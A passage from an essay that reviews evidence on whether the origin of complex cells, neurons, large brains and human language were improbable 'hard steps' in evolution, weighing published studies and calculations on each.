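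Even if the energy argument is sound and the merger was necessary, that gives no reason to think it was rare. Lane (2011), in *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, argues for rarity separately. Prokaryotes mostly cannot swallow other cells, so one seldom gets inside another. He also points to more than 1,000 species of simple eukaryotes that lack ordinary mitochondria, all of which turned out to descend from ancestors that had them. Lane puts the odds against this happening by chance at about a million to one, even if the species represent only 20 independent losses. The calculation treats each case as a coin toss between simplification and survival from before the merger, so it can't rule out a single extinction that removed all the earlier forms.

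### Calculations that point the other way

The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch and his colleague Georgi Marinov have disputed the energy argument since 2015. Their first paper calculated the ATP a cell uses on a gene as a share of all the ATP it uses in its lifetime. This share falls as cells get larger, in bacteria and eukaryotes alike. They also argued that selection is weaker in eukaryotes because their populations are smaller, so a new gene whose energy use is slightly harmful can persist by chance until it becomes useful. They conclude that large cells and small populations are enough to explain larger genomes.

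Lynch and Marinov (2017), in *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, then asked whether membrane area limits energy production at all. They estimated the ATP needed to build a new cell of volume *V*, in cubic micrometres, as

27 × *V*^0.97 billion molecules

A cell 1,000 times larger therefore takes about 800 times as much energy to build. Prokaryotes and eukaryotes fall along the same line, with no jump where mitochondria appear. Mitochondria also add less membrane than many people suppose. In the species with data, the combined outer surface of a cell's mitochondria is usually about as large as the cell's own surface, and never more than five times as large. The folded inner membrane, which makes the ATP, has 2.4 to 5.2 times the area of the outer one.

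Bacteria also seem to have spare room in their cell membranes. The enzyme that makes ATP covers about 1 per cent of the membrane in the five species Lynch and Marinov examined. If yeast or human cells had to keep all of this enzyme in their cell membranes, it would cover between 5 and 7 per cent. By a rough estimate, the proteins that feed it would take up perhaps another 30 per cent, which would make the membrane crowded. The ATP used directly to build mitochondrial membranes is about 5 per cent of the energy a small eukaryotic cell uses to grow.

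Paul Schavemaker and Sergio Muñoz-Gómez (2022), in *The role of mitochondrial energetics in the origin and diversification of eukaryotes*, took a position between the two. They calculated that prokaryotes have enough membrane at volumes between 1 and 1,000 cubic micrometres, a range that probably included the first eukaryotes. Having many small mitochondrial genomes saved little energy in cells whose own genomes had 1 to 10 million letters. At larger sizes and faster rates of division, the extra membrane and the small genomes both became important. They concluded that the first eukaryotes could have evolved without mitochondria, but that eukaryotes needed mitochondria to diversify later.

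*Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic barrier to genome complexity*, published by another group in 2020, tested Lane and Martin's comparison with more species, noting how few eukaryotes they had used. After allowing for cell size and shared ancestry, it found smaller differences in power per gene than they had reported, and concluded that energy alone was a poor explanation of the divide.

Lane and Martin replied to Lynch and Marinov in a 2016 letter, *Mitochondria, complexity, and evolutionary deficit spending*. The title refers to the energy used in evolving new proteins before they bring enough benefit to make up for it, which comparisons of modern cells can miss. In *Origin of the Eukaryotic Cell*, Lane (2017) still described mitochondria as giving cells the power of many bacteria without the need to maintain many complete bacterial genomes.

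Both sides accept that large cells have more energy per gene, but they disagree about whether a cell could become large and acquire many new genes without mitochondria. The calculations of Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez seem to me the best available answer, because they account for the number of genomes as well as membrane area. They suggest that the merger was not needed to start the process, though it may still have been necessary for animals, and so for human intelligence.

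*Thiomargarita magnifica*, a bacterium from Caribbean mangroves described in 2022, bears on both positions. It is about a centimetre long and packs its DNA and ribosomes into small compartments whose membranes make ATP. It also has over half a million copies of its genome, as Lane and Martin would predict. They had said in 2010 that a giant bacterium with fast respiration but without so many copies would refute their hypothesis. But *T. magnifica* also shows that a bacterium can move its energy production to internal membranes.

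### Whether the event was special

In *Eukaryogenesis, how special really?* (2015), Austin Booth and Ford Doolittle questioned whether the origin of eukaryotes was uniquely improbable. They argued that discoveries keep filling the gap between prokaryotes and eukaryotes. Lane and Martin's own list of traits that each occur in some prokaryote includes internal membranes, dynamic skeletons, introns (stretches that a cell cuts out of a gene's message before using it) and structures like a nucleus. Booth and Doolittle also noted that other transitions have joined independent units into larger ones, and suspected that people overrate eukaryotes because people are eukaryotes themselves. Lane and Martin replied in *Eukaryotes really are special, and mitochondria are why*.

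Booth and Doolittle argue persuasively that there is no neutral measure on which eukaryotes have done better than bacteria. But only eukaryotes have evolved complex bodies, so complex cells seem necessary for human-like intelligence.

Showing that the origin of complex cells was unlikely in the time available is harder. A commentary in the review journal Inference argues that hundreds of other lineages had the same amount of time and never produced complex cells, so there is no reason to expect complex cells on other planets. This counts against the idea that prokaryotes generally tend to become complex. But the other lineages were not independent trials after LECA's descendants had spread, because early arrivals fill niches, as discussed earlier. A better test is how often mergers of this kind happen when conditions allow them.

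### How often one cell comes to live inside another

Very few cases are known of prokaryotes living inside other prokaryotes. Lane counted two in 2011. Electron micrographs from 1979 show bacteria inside a cyanobacterium, *Pleurocapsa minor*. Mealybugs, which are sap-sucking insects, have bacteria in their cells that contain another kind of bacteria. The insect shelters and feeds both, so this is an imperfect model of two free-living microbes. In 2019 Japanese researchers described a bacterium that engulfs other cells whole, which suggests that eukaryotes are not the only cells that can do this.

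Microscopists have examined only a tiny fraction of the world's microbes, though, and even very rare entries would add up across all of them. If one microbe in a million, out of some 10^30, was a suitable host, and a bacterium got inside only once in 10^18 host lifetimes, there would have been about a million entries in every host generation. The ancient numbers are unknown, but entry alone would have to be far rarer than that to hold evolution up for a billion years. If the merger was a hard step, it seems more likely that nearly all the resulting pairs failed. The host may have digested the bacterium or died of it, or the two may have divided at different speeds.

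Eukaryotic hosts have acquired lasting partners several times, including the two cases described earlier, the chloroplasts of plants and algae and the photosynthetic bodies of the amoeba *Paulinella*. In 2024 Tyler Coale, Jonathan Zehr and colleagues reported another case in *Science*. A single-celled marine alga, *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*, contains a cyanobacterium that turns nitrogen gas into a form the alga can use. Biologists had regarded it as a resident bacterium, but X-ray images showed that it divides in step with the alga's other parts, so each daughter cell receives one. The team also compared the proteins in isolated partners with those in the whole cell and found that the alga's own genes encode many of the partner's proteins. Many of these have a similar extra stretch at one end, which probably serves as an address label. Coale and colleagues therefore called the partner an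 organelle at an early stage of evolution and named it the "nitroplast". The partnership began about 100 million years ago.

Biologists have observed the first stages of such a merger in the laboratory. In 1966 bacteria infected Kwang Jeon's cultures of *Amoeba proteus* and killed most of the amoebae. Jeon kept the survivors, and within a few years their descendants could no longer live without the bacteria.

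In *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi* (2024), Gabriel Giger, Julia Vorholt and colleagues started such partnerships deliberately by injecting bacteria into cells of the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus* with a microscopic hollow needle. The gut bacterium *E. coli* provoked the fungus into building internal walls, which stopped the partnership. But a small proportion of the fungus's spores inherited *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica*, a bacterium that naturally lives in other strains of the same fungus. The researchers repeatedly selected and grew those spores. At first, spores with bacteria did far worse than those without, but after several rounds of selection this handicap had shrunk by orders of magnitude, and the fungus had accumulated mutations. The bacterium also made its characteristic toxin in the new host.

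This experiment is close to the thought experiment of bringing about the triggering event by hand. Ordinary mutation and selection quickly improved the partnership, but the researchers supplied the selection themselves and chose a bacterium already adapted to living in a near relative of the host. One of the two bacteria failed, which suggests that partners have to be suitable, though two is a very small sample.

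All these hosts are eukaryotes, apart from the cyanobacterium and the mealybug's bacteria. Amoebas already swallow their food, and every modern eukaryote inherits a system for delivering proteins to its compartments. Their record therefore shows that mergers are fairly easy for complex cells, but it is much weaker evidence about mergers between two prokaryotes. How far it applies to the origin of mitochondria depends on which of these abilities the host already had.

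### The order in which the parts arose

Kay and colleagues tried to find out by dating gene duplications. After a duplication, the two copies of the gene can take on different functions. If all eukaryotes have both copies, the duplication happened before LECA, and the differences between the copies can be used to estimate when. The team could date duplications in 135 gene families, 95 of them from archaea and 40 from bacteria.

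Genes for the internal skeleton began to duplicate about 2.8 billion years ago. These included two needed for branched fibres, which modern cells use when they engulf food. The oldest duplications among genes for internal transport are about as old, and involve genes for moving material between the cell surface and the compartments that make proteins and lipids. Before 2.4 billion years ago, the single enzyme that archaea use to read genes had become three, each now with its own tasks in the nucleus. Genes for the digestive compartments began to duplicate about 2.4 billion years ago.

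Genes from the alphaproteobacterial partner began to duplicate about 2.2 billion years ago. The earliest included some whose products now work in the nucleus and others for machinery that imports proteins into the mitochondrion. Kay and colleagues infer that the merger was under way by then. Of the dated archaeal duplications, 85 per cent had already happened. They reject scenarios in which mitochondria came early and favour a complex archaeal host.

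They do not claim that the host was as large or complicated as a modern eukaryotic cell. The date of a duplication gives only the maximum age of the new function, because the spare copy may have taken it on later. Their method also leaves out genes with no prokaryotic relatives, including those for most of the pores through which material enters and leaves the nucleus. The digestive compartments date from about the same time as the merger, so the dates don't show whether the host swallowed its partner.

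Chen and colleagues found a similar order of events with a different method and far more species. They compared how much each gene had changed between its split from prokaryotic relatives and LECA, adjusted for how fast it evolved afterwards. By this measure, genes for the nucleus, skeleton and internal membranes had longer histories than genes for mitochondrial proteins. The method also correctly placed the chloroplast after the mitochondrion. But an earlier analysis of gene duplications, by Fernando Tria and colleagues in 2021, supported an early mitochondrion.

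Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, objects that the host's genes may have evolved unusually fast after the merger, which would make them look much older than they are. The bacterium had evolved alongside oxygen, but in his view the archaeal host had not. Once inside, the bacterium would have produced reactive oxygen compounds that damaged the host's DNA, causing a burst of mutation and strong selection for repairs. Even by low estimates, about one in 500 of the oxygen molecules that mitochondria use becomes such a compound. Speijer cites about 75 extra protein parts that joined the mitochondrion's own machinery after the merger, at first only to compensate for damage, and expects the host to have needed similar repairs.

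Speijer also asks what became of the complex hosts that never took in a bacterium. By Kay and colleagues' dates, complex hosts existed for hundreds of millions of years before mitochondria, yet no known descendant lacks mitochondrial ancestry. The Asgard archaea that biologists have managed to grow are small, with striking outgrowths but no visible internal compartments. The usual explanation is that eukaryotes with mitochondria outcompeted those without, but he thinks this fits badly with the idea that mitochondria played a minor role. Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez's calculations ease this difficulty, because mitochondria that were unnecessary at first could still have given their hosts a decisive advantage later.

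Chen and colleagues partly answer the point about rates. If faster change in the host's genome explained the result, mitochondrial proteins should look young only when their genes came from the bacterium, but they look young wherever their genes came from. Speijer's burst is still possible, since the mutation rate could have changed in complicated ways, but the late date is now more credible. Both recent studies still assume that one can recover ancient rates of change from modern genes, and any error in that assumption would affect both.

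Oxygen built up in the air between about 2.43 and 2.22 billion years ago, and on the late date the merger seems to have followed almost at once. We would expect such a short gap if the environment had been holding back complex cells, as Mills and colleagues propose. But the evidence is weak, because on a planet that completes every hard step, one of them can also come soon after it becomes possible, and because the uncertainty in the dates is about as large as the gap.

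### A search for longer proteins

In *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, Enrique Muro, Fernando Ballesteros, Bartolo Luque and Jordi Bascompte (2025) propose that complex cells were hard to evolve because of the difficulty of searching for proteins. They compared the lengths of genes and proteins in 6,519 species. Across all of them, one simple rule relates the variation in gene length within a species to the average length. They reproduce this rule with a model in which genes grow by random factors, as money grows at a varying interest rate.

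In prokaryotes, proteins lengthen along with genes. This stops once the average gene reaches about 1,500 letters, enough for a protein of 500 amino acids. After that, genes keep lengthening, but the average protein stays near 500 amino acids. The extra letters are mostly non-coding, and many of them help control when and how a cell uses the gene. Muro and colleagues place the change at the origin of eukaryotes, about 2.6 billion years ago.

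They compare it to a phase transition in computer science, where some search problems are easy until a parameter passes a critical value, and then the time needed to find a solution rises steeply. On their account, random search became too slow at finding longer working proteins. Cells escaped this limit by building genes from coding pieces separated by introns, which let them combine and regulate existing pieces instead. This makes the origin of eukaryotes resemble a complex-design step, because getting past an obstacle to blind search required a new way of searching.

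The pattern in the data is striking, but it supports the explanation only indirectly, because the species are all alive today and treating gene length as a timeline depends on the growth model. Long proteins also take more energy to make and are more likely to misfold, which could produce the same plateau. And the size of the search space cannot by itself explain a threshold at 500 amino acids. There are about 10^390 possible proteins of 300 amino acids and 10^650 of 500, and evolution could not have searched either set at random. It finds new proteins mainly by copying, joining and altering old ones, and the model does not show that this suddenly became harder at 500.

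If the date is right, the change came before the merger. That agrees with Kay and colleagues, who find that parts of the machinery for removing introns were already duplicating in the archaeal host. This order would be a problem for accounts in which the bacterium brought the introns.

### The three questions, part by part

The three questions set out earlier can now be put to each part of the transition.

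| Part | How much to specify | Would selection do the rest? | Hard with foresight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton and internal membranes | Little at a time, mostly altered copies of existing genes | No single trigger | Probably not in stages |
| The merger | A compatible pair | Yes for eukaryotic hosts, untested for two prokaryotes | Probably not, if good partners show signs |
| Gene transfer to the host | Almost nothing | Yes | No |
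| Protein import | A label and a channel, partly from existing proteins | Yes, several times | Probably not |
| Nucleus and removal of introns | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown |

Gene transfer is the clearest case. Mitochondrial genomes have at most 66 protein-coding genes, while a free-living bacterium has thousands, and in humans about 99 per cent of mitochondrial proteins come from genes in the nucleus. Such transfers still happen. In 2003 researchers in Adelaide found that DNA inserted into tobacco chloroplasts had moved to the nucleus in about one pollen grain in 16,000. Partners can die and release DNA into their host many times, while the survivors keep their own copies of the genes, so a failed transfer does little harm.

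A transferred gene helps the partner only if its protein can get back in. This seems to require matched parts, because neither a label on the protein nor a channel that recognises it is useful alone. Yet mitochondria, chloroplasts, *Paulinella* and the nitroplast all import proteins. The three later cases could adapt delivery systems that the first eukaryotes lacked, so they don't prove that the first import system was easy to evolve. Kay and colleagues' dates suggest that the first system arose within about 200 million years of the merger, partly from existing bacterial proteins.

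The nucleus is the best remaining candidate for a complex design. A barrier around the DNA is harmful unless messenger RNA can get out and proteins can get in, and the pores that allow this consist of many different proteins. Intermediate stages could have been useful, such as loose membranes around the DNA that gradually closed as the pores improved. Some cultured Asgard archaea keep much of their DNA apart from their ribosomes without a surrounding membrane. But nobody has reconstructed these stages in detail, and Kay and colleagues could not date the genes that would help most.

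The evidence now favours the view that an archaeal lineage assembled mostly useful parts over a long time, and that the merger came fairly late in that process. The merger fits the chance-event kind of hard step better than the complex-design kind, because the partners already had nearly everything they needed, though it is doubtful that it was rare enough to be a hard step at all. Later cells merged repeatedly, which is evidence against its rarity if the host could already engulf other cells, but hardly any evidence if the host was a simple archaeon. There is no good evidence that the transition as a whole required many matched changes at once. But the other Asgard archaea had similar starting materials and apparently stayed simple, and no one has explained why.

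Several findings would change this assessment. Speijer suggests looking for an archaeon with a nucleus and the ability to engulf its prey. Finding one, or finding a eukaryote whose ancestors never had mitochondria, would confirm that complexity could arise before the merger. He also proposes growing Asgard archaea together with alphaproteobacteria for long periods. If stable partnerships formed repeatedly, the merger would no longer look like a hard step even between simple cells, though failure in a few flasks would be weak evidence because an ocean holds vastly more cells. The case for a freak accident would be much stronger if better molecular clocks showed that the host's genes changed in a short burst after the bacterium entered. Showing that the nuclear pore, or some other part, gave no benefit until many of its proteins were in place would point to a complex design instead.

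## Candidate hard steps in the evolution of brains and language

After complex cells made animal bodies possible, most animal lineages kept small nervous systems, and only one led to humans. Four transitions after complex cells are candidates for hard steps: the first neurons, large and flexible brains, the enlarged human brain, and language. Probably not all four were hard, because hard steps tend to be spread over the whole habitable period on planets where intelligent life evolves, and these transitions all fall within roughly the last 700 million years. The last two fall mostly within the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees, which probably include at most one hard step.

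### Neurons: one origin or two

A neuron carries electrical signals along thin extensions and passes them to other cells, usually by releasing chemicals at a junction called a synapse. Almost all animals have neurons. The exceptions are sponges and tiny flat sea animals called placozoans. Shulman and Bostrom took nervous systems to have evolved only once and, partly for that reason, suspected that early neurons might have been far harder to design than they seem. A second, independent origin would weaken that suspicion, because neurons had to evolve only once for us to be here to observe them.

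Neurons may have a second origin in the comb jellies, or ctenophores, transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* lists several reasons to think they evolved neurons separately. They have unusual three-part synapses and their own set of small messenger proteins, and they lack several of the simpler messenger molecules that other animals use. According to *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, some of their neurons are also fused into one continuous net, whereas the nervous systems of nearly all animals consist of separate cells. The fusion is weak evidence of a separate origin because a few neurons in other animals also fuse, and *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* describes the trait as probably a later specialisation.

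The number of times neurons appear to have evolved also depends on the order in which the oldest animal groups branched off. If comb jellies branched off first and placozoans after sponges, a single origin requires one gain of neurons and two later losses, in sponges and placozoans, while two origins require only two gains. If sponges branched off first, a single origin requires only one loss, so both accounts involve two changes and are equally simple.

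A chart in Scientific American shows studies since 2008 alternating over whether sponges or comb jellies branched off first from other animals. One study, also reported there, followed how chromosomes broke and fused in early animals and concluded that comb jellies came first. Steenwyk and King reached the opposite conclusion in *Science* in November 2025. All 490 of their statistically significant tests favoured sponges, and another 295 were inconclusive. Their result makes a single origin of neurons easier to defend but does not rule out two. A 2025 review, *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, still describes the relationship between comb-jelly neurons and other neurons as unclear.

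The evidence is better on whether the first neurons needed a complex design. Single-celled relatives of animals already have electrical channels and several of the proteins that neurons use to release chemicals. Glass sponges have no neurons, but they send electrical impulses through their fused tissue to stop their feeding current. The intermediate stages could also have been useful. One proposal described in the 2025 review is that the first nerve nets coordinated contractions or beating hairs. The biologist Gáspár Jékely has suggested that cells signalled chemically before they had nerve-like wiring. A cell that makes its neighbours contract helps a small animal move, and a longer extension lets the cell reach more distant ones.

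Today's simplest nerve nets should not be treated as surviving examples of that first stage. *Revisiting nerve nets* (Jokura and Jékely, 2026) describes the inner net of the freshwater polyp *Hydra*. In the small animal that one team reconstructed, this net has only 20 neurons, of at least five shapes. They connect only to their immediate neighbours, through interlocking protrusions, and have no ordinary synapses. Jokura and Jékely argue that nets like this are specialised ways of controlling certain kinds of body. They call the comb-jelly net a convergent solution, which could be true even if neurons themselves evolved only once.

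The evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that neurons were a hard step, but it does not rule it out. Even if neurons evolved twice, part of Shulman and Bostrom's concern would remain. No comb jelly has evolved a large brain, so the kind of neuron that can form one may still have arisen only once.

### Large brains in octopuses, birds and mammals

Octopuses and humans descend from the same tiny wormlike ancestor. Octopuses evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools, remember and communicate visually. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise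 themselves in a mirror.

These abilities could have been inherited from a cleverer common ancestor or evolved separately. For birds and mammals, the 2025 evidence favours separate evolution of at least the main sensory circuits. Mammals process sights and sounds in the neocortex, a layered sheet on the outside of the brain. Birds process them in clusters of neurons without the same layers, yet the signals pass through a similar series of input, intermediate and output cells. Biologists had long disagreed about whether this similarity was inherited.

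In *Science* in February 2025, Fernando García-Moreno's team in Spain reported how these circuits form in the embryos of chicks, geckos and mice. Corresponding neurons arose at different times and in different parts of the brain, and their patterns of gene activity diverged early. In the same issue, Henrik Kaessmann's team in Heidelberg compared brain cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds shared most types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen the activity of other neurons, with mice and reptiles. The excitatory neurons had diverged, except in the region of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have assembled similar circuits separately, from a partly shared stock of cells. A raven's brain weighs only about 14 grams but has roughly 1.2 billion neurons in the region corresponding to the cortex, about as many as a capuchin monkey has.

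Shulman's slides give three ways to read such cases:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from an early nervous system.
- Crow-level or octopus-level intelligence evolves easily, but there is a hard step between it and human intelligence.
- The wormlike ancestor happened to have a type of nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, and observers find themselves only on planets where that happened.

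The third reading is hard to rule out. All the clever animals descend from that ancestor, so we can't tell how lucky its design was from the number of times they evolved large brains. But the ancestor also gave rise to nematode worms, some of which have only about 300 neurons, so a good starting design would not have been enough by itself.

The lineages may have shared favourable conditions as well as an ancestor. Crows, elephants and primates all evolved their large brains after an asteroid impact wiped out the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago. In 2022 Ornella Bertrand and colleagues found that mammals' brains became smaller relative to their bodies after the impact, and caught up about 10 million years later. If big-brained land animals depended on that extinction, birds and mammals are not fully independent trials. The octopus is a better test because its ancestors lived in the sea,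 but soft bodies seldom fossilise, so there is hardly any record of how octopus brains grew.

The other limit is that an animal's intelligence may not scale. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be adapted to anything else. A crow's brain might work by methods that can't be extended beyond a crow's level of intelligence. Still, the convergent cases make it unlikely that there was a hard step between the first simple nervous systems and the memory, learning and tool use of these animals. They are much weaker evidence about the remaining steps to human intelligence.

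No other living lineage has covered that distance, but this is weak evidence that it was hard. The first species with technology can occupy the niche of dominant tool-user everywhere, and humans have also caused mass extinctions. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect most civilisations to find no equals on their own planet, even if such intelligence evolves easily. (This would not follow if most intelligent species lacked the means to build technology. But all their convergent examples can handle tools, with the possible exception of whales and dolphins.)

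### From ape brain to human brain

The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and most of the difference arose in the last 3 million years. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a way to count a brain's cells by dissolving the tissue into a uniform soup and counting the nuclei in samples. In 2009 her group reported that an adult man's brain has about 86 billion neurons and a similar number of other cells, as expected for a primate brain of that size.

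Primate brains grow roughly in proportion to their number of neurons. In rodents, the neurons also get larger as the brain grows, so by Herculano-Houzel's estimate a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, two to two and a half times as many as a chimpanzee's. An African elephant has three times as many neurons in total as a human, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, which is important for controlling movement, and only about 5.6 billion are in the cortex.

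These counts suggest that the human lineage mainly enlarged a kind of brain that primates already had. They do not rule out changes in wiring. For example, the bundle of fibres that connects the main language areas reaches much further into the temporal lobe in humans than in chimpanzees. But the counts can be explained without a new kind of brain that needed many matched mutations together.

The enlargement may have depended on a few accidents in copying genes. One of them produced ARHGAP11B, a partial copy of an older gene. The copy appeared in the human lineage after the split from chimpanzees. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues in Dresden introduced it into mouse embryos. It increased the number of cells that produce neurons for the cortex, and in about half of the embryos it caused folds in the normally smooth cortex. The following year they traced the effect to a single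 DNA letter that had changed from C to G, which altered how cells splice the gene's RNA and gave the protein a new ending. Without that change, the copy behaved much like the original gene. In 2020 the group put the human gene into marmosets, which are small monkeys, and the fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex.

This is another real case of producing a triggering event by hand. Because the change is a single letter, we can also roughly estimate the wait for it. Suppose there were 50,000 breeding individuals, each with two copies of the gene, and this change occurred about four times per billion copies in each generation. It would then appear about once every 2,500 generations. If it gave a 1 per cent advantage and survived 2 per cent of the time, the average wait would be 125,000 generations, or about 3 million years. That is less than a thousandth of the Earth's habitable period,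 so this event was not a hard step by itself.

NOTCH2NL began as a partial, nonworking copy of the gene NOTCH2 in a common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas. Perhaps 3 to 4 million years ago, in the human lineage, DNA copied from NOTCH2 repaired it, according to two 2018 papers from David Haussler's group in California and Pierre Vanderhaeghen's in Belgium. Further duplications then produced several working copies, which keep the stem cells of the cortex dividing for longer before they turn into neurons. People who lack the stretch of chromosome 1 that contains most of these copies often have small heads, and people in whom it is duplicated often have large ones.

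These duplications both happened by luck, and their results were simple given the genes already there, but neither seems likely to have been a chance-event step. That would require the human brain to have depended on that particular accident. Many genes affect how long the cortex's stem cells keep dividing, so a different mutation could probably have had a similar effect.

A larger brain was not always an advantage, either. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligence can slow an animal's development, and that learning benefits animals less if they are likely to die young. Most lineages may have stayed at the level of apes because a bigger brain brought them too little benefit, rather than because they lacked a rare mutation.

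### Language as a single mutation

The best-known proposal for a single lucky step in human evolution is the origin of language. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick set it out in *Why Only Us* (2016). In their theory, the core of language is an operation called Merge, which combines two units, such as words, into a set. That set can itself be merged with another unit, so "read" and "books" give {read, books}, and adding "will" gives {will, {read, books}}. Repeating the operation produces an unlimited number of structured expressions.

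Berwick and Chomsky argue that an animal either has Merge or doesn't, and that only modern humans have it. They propose that it arose in one individual in Africa through a single mutation, which perhaps rewired part of the brain, and that it first helped with thinking rather than communication. A new way of thinking can benefit the first person who has it, even if nobody else can yet share the language. In *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), written with Johan Bolhuis and Ian Tattersall, they had already argued that language should not be equated with communication.

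If Berwick and Chomsky are right, Merge closely fits the definition of a chance event, because a single change completed a brain that was almost ready. They also argue that Merge had to spread between the appearance of modern humans and their departure from Africa, a period they think was too short for a series of mutations.

de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested that part of the argument. They accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions and divided the probability into two factors, the chance that a mutation with advantage *s* arises and the chance that it then spreads to everyone. For a single new mutation in a population of more than a few hundred, the second factor is approximately

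1 − e^(−2*s*/(2 + *s*))

(For small advantages this is about *s*, or half the 2*s* used earlier, because their model has twice as much random variation.)

For the first factor, de Boer and colleagues used a result by the geneticist H. Allen Orr. If a species is already well adapted, only a few of the possible mutations are improvements, and the sizes of those improvements follow an exponential distribution. The share of beneficial mutations with an advantage of at least *s* is then e^(−α*s*). Measurements in viruses gave values of α between 37 and 53, but they chose 30, which makes large improvements more common. The table shows the results of the two formulas.

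| Advantage *s* | Share of beneficial mutations at least this large | Chance that a mutation of this size spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 30% | 0.01% | 23% |
| 100% | about 1 in 10 trillion | 49% |

A mutation that doubled its carriers' number of surviving offspring would probably have a good chance of spreading, but it would almost never arise. de Boer and colleagues simulated a population of 1,500 that accumulated random improvements until their combined advantage reached 100 per cent. This took about 16 improvements on average in their model. Almost every simulation included at least one improvement of between 10 and 40 per cent, but a single mutation supplying the whole advantage was practically ruled out. Smaller mutations can spread at the same time, so the short time available is not evidence for a single mutation either.

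The result relies on measurements in viruses, which may not apply to humans, as de Boer and colleagues acknowledge. It also depends on Merge having given an enormous advantage. A mutation that gave a 10 per cent advantage would not have been especially rare, and it could have spread through most of a population of 1,500 in a few hundred generations.

The model's most important weakness is its assumption that smaller improvements were available and that each was useful by itself. If Merge can't be divided, there were no such improvements. A low probability is then no objection, because everyone who asks about the origin of language belongs to a species in which it happened. With 15,000 births per generation for 4,000 generations and about 70 new mutations in each child, there would be some 4 billion mutations. Even if all of them were beneficial, the chance that one gave a 100 per cent advantage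 would be only about 1 in 2,500. On this reading, the calculation shows how Merge could have been a hard step, and the dispute depends on whether partial versions were possible.

Cedric Boeckx, who also worked on the model with de Boer, had argued with Pedro Tiago Martins in *Language evolution and complexity considerations* (2019) that even if Merge is indivisible as a mathematical operation, the brain's ability to carry it out may have needed several mutations. Berwick and Chomsky replied in *All or nothing* (2019) that Martins and Boeckx had misunderstood the operation and that nothing justified dividing it into steps, though they accepted that human language as a whole must have evolved in many steps.

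Martins and Boeckx seem to have the stronger argument. An ability can be all-or-nothing by definition while the brain that supports it evolves gradually. For instance, a brain that can hold only two items in memory could combine two words but not combine the result with a third, and each increase in memory would allow longer expressions. But nobody has identified the mutations or shown that each was useful, so a single decisive mutation remains possible for some part of language.

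### Language as a matched code

Prokopenko and colleagues disagree with both sides. They think language was hard for the same reason as the genetic code, because several parts had to fit together, in this case across a whole group of speakers. Their term for such a transition is an "algorithmic bottleneck", and they require three conditions to hold jointly:

1. Symbolic encoding: signs stand for things or actions by convention, so that information is partly separate from its immediate physical effect.
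2. Interpretive machinery: something turns the signs into results.
3. Recursive closure: the encoded information helps to specify, maintain or regulate the machinery that reads it.

In language, the machinery is the shared grammar and meanings that listeners use to interpret speech. Language meets the third condition because people use it to teach and set rules, which shapes the people who will later interpret it. Language can also direct thought, since a speaker can tell a listener what to do next.

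The honeybee's dance shows where Prokopenko and colleagues draw the line. A bee returning to the hive dances to indicate the direction and distance of food, and other bees fly there. The dance is symbolic in a minimal sense and refers to something out of sight. But bees can't put one message inside another or negate one, and the dance leaves no lasting record that later bees could change or add to. Speech leaves no physical record either, but teaching, repetition and storytelling preserve it across generations.

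They model the difficulty with two games, as they do for the genetic code. In the first, a speaker and a listener have to agree on what signals mean. The speaker would find it easiest to use one signal for everything, while the listener would find it easiest if every object had its own signal. The number of possible compromises is enormous, and different groups may settle on incompatible ones or keep changing.

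The second game concerns cooperation. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry suggested that protolanguage began when early *Homo erectus* scavenged the carcasses of large animals. Whoever found a carcass had to tell others about something they couldn't see and recruit them to work together. Prokopenko and colleagues model such situations partly with the Stag Hunt. Suppose two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 units of food each, a hunter who goes after hares always gets 3, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag yields more food on average only if the other hunter is more than 75 per cent likely to join in. So stag hunting spreads if 80 per cent of a population does it, but disappears if only 70 per cent does.

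Prokopenko and colleagues argue that the two games depend on each other. A reliable language makes cooperation safer, and successful cooperation rewards people who share a language. A failure in one also damages the other. The combined system may then have a saddle point, which is like a mountain pass, the lowest point along a ridge and the highest point on the path between two valleys. A ball rolling down the ridge towards the pass has to stay almost exactly on the crest, because a small push sends it down one side. They conjecture that only a narrow range of histories leads through such a point to full language, and that other species settle into stable forms of communication without symbols.

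This also offers an answer to the argument from dates. The bottleneck need not involve a long wait, because a lineage that fails to pass it may never get another chance. The transition would then resemble Shulman and Bostrom's quick dead ends, which do not affect the average spacing of hard steps.

The argument makes language a plausible complex-design step but does not establish that it was one. Prokopenko and colleagues present the argument as a conjecture, and they do not simulate the evolution of language or estimate how narrow the range of successful histories is. An unstable threshold can also be easy for small groups to cross by chance. In a band of ten, one person changing their mind can raise cooperation from 70 to 80 per cent, and there were many bands over many generations in which this could happen. Members of a band were often related too, which made cheating less attractive.

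A modern case suggests that settling on a shared code is not the difficult part of evolving language. In Nicaragua in the late 1970s and early 1980s, new schools brought together deaf children who had no common sign language. Within a few years they had created one, and later groups of children made its grammar more systematic. This shows that a population with modern human brains can establish a new shared language quickly, though it doesn't show that such brains were easy to evolve.

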